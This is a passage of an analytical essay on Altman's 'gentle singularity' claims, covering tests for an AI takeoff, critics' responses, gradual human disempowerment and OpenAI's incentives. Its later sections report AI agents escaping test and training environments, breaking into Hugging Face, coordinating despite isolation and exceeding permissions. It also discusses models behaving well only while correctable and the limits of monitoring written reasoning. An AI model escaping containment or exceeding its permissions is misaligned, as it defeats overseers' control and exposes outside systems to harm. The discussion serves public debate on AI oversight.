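4. Someone outside the laboratories publishes the verdict by a fixed date, such as the end of 2028. If the first three conditions are unmet by then, the announcement of June 2025 counts as premature.

The first condition is not enough by itself. The 2024 bend in Epoch's index was close to a doubling, and human researchers probably caused it, so anyone relying on speed alone would have come close to declaring a takeoff. The second condition excludes progress that a company has bought with more people and chips. The third requires more than one good year, because it follows Axios's description of full recursive self-improvement, in which AI can "repeatedly" help to build stronger successors with minimal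 human guidance.

The takeoff had not started by late 2026, according to these conditions. The index was still rising at its old rate, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic claimed to have taken people out of the process.

Altman could fairly object that doubling is too high a threshold for a takeoff that begins gently. A weak feedback loop might take years to double the pace, and a test that detects a takeoff only once it is obvious is of limited use. The threshold could be lower, such as a quarter faster, or about 19 points a year. But estimates of the present rate already range from 14 to 16, so an increase of that size would be hard to distinguish from noise. A lower threshold would detect a takeoff earlier but produce more false alarms. People can reasonably choose either, provided they choose before seeing the results.

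The fifth claim needs the same treatment. Robert Szczerba, a technology executive whom The Week quotes from Forbes, thinks Altman may be right that a gentler singularity is under way but sees no evidence of a runaway cycle beyond human control. He advises business owners to know what "evidence would show autonomy increasing faster than their controls". Governments could ask the laboratories to identify such evidence too, for instance by setting how many escapes from test environments in a year would count as losing control.

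Marcus has done something of this kind with Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI. Around the start of 2025 the two bet on how many of ten difficult tasks AI would be able to do by the end of 2027. The tasks range from mastering the basics of an unfamiliar video game within hours to writing Pulitzer-calibre books and making Nobel-calibre discoveries. Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight. In the summer of 2026 Marcus put the number at "no more than two", though he is a party to the bet.

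The two men agreed in advance on the bet's list, threshold and deadline. But the bet measures how capable AI has become, not what caused the progress. Brundage could win because companies spent enough money and hired enough researchers, without any self-sustaining loop. He could also lose during a takeoff, if AI had become very good at improving algorithms but still couldn't write a good novel. To test Altman's second claim, someone would have to offer him a different bet, on the rate of progress and how much of it still depends on people.

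## Forecast, hope or reassurance?

A bet like that could show whether a takeoff has started, but not whether it will be gentle. Altman uses "gentle" only in his title. It could mean that change will be gradual, that it will be manageable, so people can cope with it as it happens, or that it will be safe, so people survive it and stay in charge of their future.

A gradual change can still be unmanageable if it outpaces people's ability to adapt, and a manageable change can still be unsafe, because people may cope comfortably with something that is harming them. High blood pressure, for example, often causes no symptoms for years, and the first sign of it may be a stroke. Altman offers his smooth curve as a reason to expect gradual change and people's record of adapting as a reason to expect manageable change, but for safety he offers only a plan to achieve it.

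### What Altman feared in 2015

In *Machine intelligence, part 1*, a 2015 blog post, Altman called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He warned that progress might look slow and then "go vertical", so that things got out of control very quickly. But he added in brackets that it might be more gradual, and that "we may barely perceive it happening". He thought then that a transition people barely noticed might still be deadly, but by 2025 he was treating the fact that they had barely noticed as a reason for calm.

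Altman warned that a machine pursuing some other goal might use up resources that people live on, with no more malice than people feel towards bacteria when they wash their hands. As a student in Stanford's AI lab, he had learned that programs often reach their goals in ways nobody predicted. He thought humanity might have no way to survive such a machine. One of his favourite explanations for the apparent absence of aliens was that intelligent species always build machines that wipe them out. Some people saw the danger but thought such a machine was impossible or very far off, which he called "sloppy, dangerous thinking".

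Altman wrote this before he helped found OpenAI, as *Sam Altman's 2015 blog posts Machine Intelligence* points out. In June 2015, when he ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, he told a conference that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world", though there would be great companies in the meantime. *Sam Altman Investing in ‘AI Safety Research’* (Galef, 2015) also quotes him as saying that if he were President Obama, he might commit $100 billion to AI safety research. Unlike the blog post, the remark about great companies sounds half-joking.

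Altman may have had good reasons to change his mind. The language models of 2025 learned from human writing and mostly did what their users asked, which made them quite different from the single-minded optimiser he had in mind ten years earlier. But he doesn't mention this in the essay, or say that he ever thought differently.

### Mowshowitz's critique

In an almost line-by-line response on thezvi, Mowshowitz objects to Altman's promise that people in the 2030s will still love their families and swim in lakes. He points out that people did all of that in 1000 BCE, and plausibly in 100,000 BCE, so Altman is promising little more than that people will be alive. Altman does add that the decade will be wildly different in other ways, so he isn't hiding the scale of the change. But people could still love their families and swim in lakes without any say in their own government, so the promise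 offers no reassurance about control.

On adaptation, Mowshowitz objects that superintelligence would also be better than people at whatever new jobs they retrained for. He allows one exception, for work that only counts if a human does it, such as playing in a chess tournament for people. Altman relies on that exception when he expects some jobs to survive. It is unclear how many jobs it covers. Plenty of people would pay extra for a human nurse or singer, but fewer would care whether a human did their accounts.

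Altman's plan fares worst. Mowshowitz summarises it as solving alignment, spreading superintelligence widely and then muddling through. He finds this contradictory, because AI that acts on "what we collectively really want" cannot also do whatever each user asks. If a landlord asked for every legal way to drive out a tenant, an AI that serves its user would help, while one that serves the collective might refuse. Altman could reply that the "broad bounds" he wants society to set would settle such cases, as laws already limit what people may do with their freedom. That removes the contradiction, but all the difficult decisions then depend on where society sets the bounds, and Altman does not propose any.

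Altman's example of misalignment, social media feeds, also makes the first step look easier than it may be. The feeds do what their owners want, and engineers know how to build ones that would serve users better. The forecaster Eli Lifland, whom Mowshowitz quotes, worries most that nobody will be able to align a superintelligence with any goal at all.

On policy, Mowshowitz defends Altman up to a point. The journalist Matt Yglesias asked which new policies a much richer world should consider. Mowshowitz replies that anyone who names a painful trade-off before it becomes unavoidable invites attack and gains nothing. But he doubts that any social contract would hold once superintelligence existed, because nothing would force the powerful to keep to it, though he thinks they might treat everyone else well anyway.

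He reads the essay's closing wish for an uneventful passage as a message that OpenAI has everything under control, "so don't regulate me". Altman doesn't write this, and he acknowledges "serious challenges" and wants society to set limits. But a reader who took the essay at face value would see little urgency in setting them, because Altman mostly confines the dangers to one passage near the end and describes the benefits almost everywhere else.

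### Losing control in small steps

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how gradual, comfortable change could end in disaster. In its scenario, AI improves in small steps and no AI plots against anyone, but people still permanently lose control of their civilisation.

The argument starts from why economies and governments serve people. People steer them openly by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, but also have influence because economies and governments need them to function. About 60% of American GDP goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. Even a dictator needs people to staff the police. If AI does the work instead, this second kind of influence disappears and the first weakens, since a strike by workers nobody needs has no force. Governments that live on oil revenue illustrate the result, as they depend less on taxpayers,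 who tend to have less say.

Competition would push people to hand work over to AI. A company that insists on human approval for every decision loses business to one that doesn't, and an army that insists on it may lose a war. Governments could tax AI companies and share out the money, but citizens would then depend on the state for their income when the state no longer relied on taxing them for revenue.

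Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people get richer but control a shrinking share of the economy, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. This table uses invented growth rates to show how relative disempowerment can become absolute. People's income grows by 5% a year, while the whole economy, including a part that AI systems run for their own purposes, grows by 15%.

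| Years | People's income | Whole economy | People's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100% |
| 10 | 163 | 405 | 40% |
| 20 | 265 | 1,640 | 16% |
| 30 | 432 | 6,620 | 7% |

Incomes would rise about fourfold in thirty years. Few populations have seen growth that fast for that long, so life would probably feel better than manageable. But the economy would grow 66-fold, and people would end up directing about 7% of it. If land prices rose as fast as the economy, people could afford only a fifteenth as much land as before.

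People might get no warning from wages either. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model in which wages rise early in automation, then collapse before AI has taken over the last tasks.

If they are right, the first step of Altman's plan is not enough, because every AI could do what its owner asked while the economy as a whole drifted away from what people want.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, replies that handing decisions to AI may not be bad. It points out that people are often selfish and incompetent, and that well-aligned AI might run things better and so give them more effective control. It also suggests that people could deal with the problems of gradual disempowerment as they emerge, whereas a sudden takeover might leave no time. That works only if people notice the problems while they still have the power to act. Kulveit and colleagues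 propose measurements that would help, such as AI's share of GDP and the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes.

People could also keep their influence by owning the machines and living on the profits. This protects them only as long as the state enforces their property rights. Unlike workers who lose their savings, people who live entirely on investments would have no wages to fall back on if they lost them.

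Each person might have a loyal AI adviser to look after their interests. In a discussion of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, one of Kulveit's co-authors tentatively suggests that such advisers might still fail at problems that need everyone to cooperate, such as an arms race among neighbouring governments. AI diplomats might negotiate an end to the race, or they might compete to lock their own sides into commitments that make a settlement impossible. The outcome depends on whether such problems get easier or harder as everyone gets smarter together, which nobody knows.

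In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Jedlička (2026) objects that these scenarios leave out resistance. Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes things worse, such as companies using their profits to influence politics, but little that counteracts it. Yet people who feel they are losing influence tend to organise. Borrowing an image from the historian Alex Roland, Jedlička says that new technology opens a door and people decide whether to go through it.

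Jedlička thinks the mere prospect of superintelligence could set off major conflict, a break he calls a "social singularity". This is a serious objection to the view that people will lose power smoothly, but it doesn't help Altman much. Resistance would make the transition eventful, and a transition without resistance may not be safe.

Some of the drift could begin before AI runs anything on its own. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, predicts that workers will first compete against teams of people and AI. If those teams let the AI's values shape their work and are still more efficient, important work could move away from what people care about even while people nominally do it. That would be a milder loss than the permanent one Kulveit and colleagues describe.

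### Too harmless or too close?

Mowshowitz thinks Altman makes superintelligence sound too harmless, while Marcus thinks he makes it sound too close. Hours after the essay appeared, Marcus asked on X whether Elizabeth Holmes had also made bigger and bigger promises that were harder to keep. Holmes ran Theranos, a blood-testing company once worth $9 billion that collapsed after investigators found its leaders had deceived investors about its technology.

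In *Sam Altman Goes Off at AI Skeptic*, Wilkins reports Altman's reply that he couldn't tell whether Marcus was a troll or "just extremely intellectually dishonest". Altman pointed to hundreds of millions of happy users and the fifth-biggest website in the world. Marcus answered that he would be praising OpenAI if not for the hype, much of it from Altman, about what the technology could do now and soon.

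The comparison with Theranos is unfair in an important respect, because patients couldn't easily check whether Theranos's tests worked, but anyone can try ChatGPT. Altman makes that point well in his reply, but he overlooks that a popular chatbot doesn't show that superintelligence is near. Since then, AI seems to have produced new mathematics roughly when he said it would, so the charge of hype is weaker against his short-range forecasts than it was in June 2025, though his longer-range forecasts are as uncertain as before.

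A critic can consistently accuse Altman of both hype and false reassurance, because the first charge concerns the chance that superintelligence arrives soon and the second concerns the chance that it goes badly if it arrives. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that Altman puts the chance of it arriving soon at 90% and the chance of it going badly if it does arrive at 5%. The chance of a disaster soon is then 4.5%. A critic who put them at 20% and 50% would get 10%, and so would be more worried than Altman despite thinking superintelligence less likely.

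*Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*, by the economics writer James Pethokoukis, treats the essay as a serious piece that was also meant to persuade. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had recently warned of 20% unemployment, and the Pew Research Center had found that only 17% of Americans viewed AI positively, compared with 56% of experts. Pethokoukis thinks Altman responded by describing superintelligence as certain to come, but gradually, so that the future would "feel inevitable rather than threatening" and people would stop resisting it.

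### What OpenAI stands to gain

Pethokoukis calls Altman "hardly a disinterested observer", and Altman's own account of the business supports this. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) admits that OpenAI looks weird for "buying huge amounts of compute while our revenue is relatively small". A company in that position needs investors who expect much larger revenue. In September 2026 Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported in *OpenAI targets $30 billion funding at $1.4 trillion valuation* that the company was seeking at least $30 billion. That valuation makes sense only if AI becomes far more powerful and governments let OpenAI sell it. The company therefore benefits if people believe both that superintelligence is close and that they will cope with it.

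OpenAI's interest in regulation is less simple. In 2023 Altman and Marcus testified together before a Senate committee in favor of regulating AI, but Altman later backed away from strong rules, according to Wilkins. By September 2026 OpenAI was calling for mandatory national rules, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. The call may be sincere, but such rules can also suit a market leader, which can afford compliance more easily than small rivals can.

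A claim isn't false just because the person making it benefits from it. An umbrella seller who forecasts rain may be right, but his customers learn nothing from the forecast if he would have made it in any weather. For the same reason, readers should give little weight to statements that rest on Altman's word alone, such as his report that scientists have become much more productive. His argument about exponential growth doesn't rest on his word, so readers can judge it as they would anyone else's. Talk of danger can also serve the company, because it implies that the product is extraordinarily powerful. Readers who dismiss Altman's reassurances as self-interested should therefore be just as suspicious of his warnings.

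### Gentleness through gradual release

A more sympathetic reader can take gentleness as a goal. "May we scale smoothly" is a wish, and OpenAI's strategy for fulfilling it is iterative deployment. The company releases each new level of AI as it comes, so that people can find its faults and adjust before the next one. Altman writes in *Our principles* that society and technology "co-evolve, and that requires time". He traces the strategy to OpenAI's worry about releasing GPT-2's weights in 2019. He now thinks the worry was misplaced, but he calls the strategy it led to one of the most important things the company has figured out. He says gradual release isn't OpenAI's only safety strategy, and he expects periods when AI companies and governments will have to solve serious problems together "before proceeding further".

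Gradual release assumes that each model is similar enough to the last for people to learn what to expect from the next. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, Mowshowitz calls OpenAI's assumptions far too strong. He thinks AI has already gone through several abrupt changes, and that many current trends in its behaviour would reverse in sufficiently capable systems. For example, an AI that behaves well while people can correct it might stop doing so once they can't. Gradual release also doesn't help with problems inside the company, and OpenAI's most serious incidents of 2026 happened during training and testing.

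Pethokoukis is sympathetic to the gentle view for a different reason: important technologies have usually taken a long time to move from the laboratory to the market. He doubts the timetable. Soon after the essay appeared, he found no sign of a singularity in economic data, business adoption or financial markets, only in chief executives' statements and the level of investment. But he writes for readers who want faster growth, and he isn't asking for a slower singularity. He ends his remarks on the timetable with "So, faster, please, I guess?" He is more concerned with jobs and growth than with control.

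### An eventful year

Altman's wish for an uneventful passage did not come true in 2026, at least inside the laboratories. In July OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a security test. METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another. Axios reported that OpenAI then paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reported that the company also stopped a quarter of its production engineering projects so the engineers could work on security.

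On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling for outside evaluators inside AI companies, an industry agreement on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. The news agency ANI reported that Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment to admit evaluators. Three days later, Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026) reported his view that safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast OpenAI moves.

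This view was tested later that month, when an OpenAI agent escaped its training environment and reached the internet. The company paused training and testing of its most capable models. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, then reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* that OpenAI had dropped its plan for an October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its permissions.

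A defender could reasonably say that a gentle passage looks like this, with companies catching dangerous behaviour before release and stopping. But the gentleness then comes from companies' intervention, whereas Altman's essay credits it to the shape of the curve and to human adaptability. In July, the intervention also came late, because nobody noticed the agents' escape as it happened. By December, people outside the laboratories were having problems too. *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) describes a spate of hacks amid major technology outages, though in some cases people only suspected that AI was involved.

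### From a smooth curve to limits

Altman's tone went back and forth during the year. TechRadar's *We will learn quickly and course correct* compared *Our principles* with the 2025 essay and found that the language had "softened significantly". Three months later he declared that humanity was in the singularity. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) describes a 14 September post in which he named two ways AI could go very badly: people could lose control of the future to AI, or power could collect in a single person or company. In October he told staff about three proposals for developing AI safely, according to The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*. In one, a single company "melts everyone else's GPUs", the chips that AI runs on. Describing that proposal does not mean he endorsed it, but such a future would not be uneventful.

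On 30 November, four years after the launch of ChatGPT, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future*. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that it sets out two principles. The first is that AI companies should agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed people. These limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. The second is that a company should have to show that its safeguards are sufficient before it passes each threshold. Altman and Brockman write that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than give up human control over the future.

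Altman's position has changed since 2025, when he wrote that nobody knew how far beyond human intelligence AI could go, "but we are about to find out". He now wants society to decide how far it should go. He also no longer treats alignment as enough, and warns in the new post that even a perfectly aligned system may be beyond human control if it is far beyond human understanding. Kulveit and colleagues reached a similar conclusion, but their worry is competition among many obedient systems. Business Today reports that Altman and Brockman strongly disagree with gradually handing control to AI, with Altman saying, "I don't want to be a Labrador."

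The proposal lacks most of what would make it work. Constantin notes that it doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respected it, or what would happen if one did not. OpenAI suggests measuring progress partly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. If a text has *N* words and the model gave the words that actually came next the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, then

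perplexity = exp(−(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *N*)

A model that gave every correct word a one-in-ten chance would score 10, and better models score lower. Companies could compare scores only if they all used the same text and divided it up the same way. The score also compares models only with each other, although the limits are supposed to govern how far AI exceeds people.

According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), OpenAI wants the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, and would use other evaluations as well. That condition could matter soon, because researchers now check models partly by reading their written reasoning, and Brockman expects this to work less well as models do more of their computing without writing it down.

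OpenAI has a competitive interest in shared limits because they would also hold back its rivals, and it says its September pause came "at a real competitive cost". Such limits may still be a good idea. Anthropic acted the same day without waiting for an agreement. Landymore reports that Anthropic delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks and promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Amodei conceded that he had previously called for 60 days.

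Altman still expects AI to advance quickly. In his post on X announcing the proposal, he wrote that he loved technological acceleration but "I love people more". The next day he told an Amazon conference that progress had accelerated sharply in 2026 and that he expected it to accelerate again in 2027, as Business Standard's *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'* (2026) reported. He said OpenAI's next class of models would be the smartest thing humanity knows of in the universe. In June 2025 he expected people to cope because progress was smooth and they adapt to almost anything. He now wants companies to agree on limits that keep people in control, but they have not yet done so.
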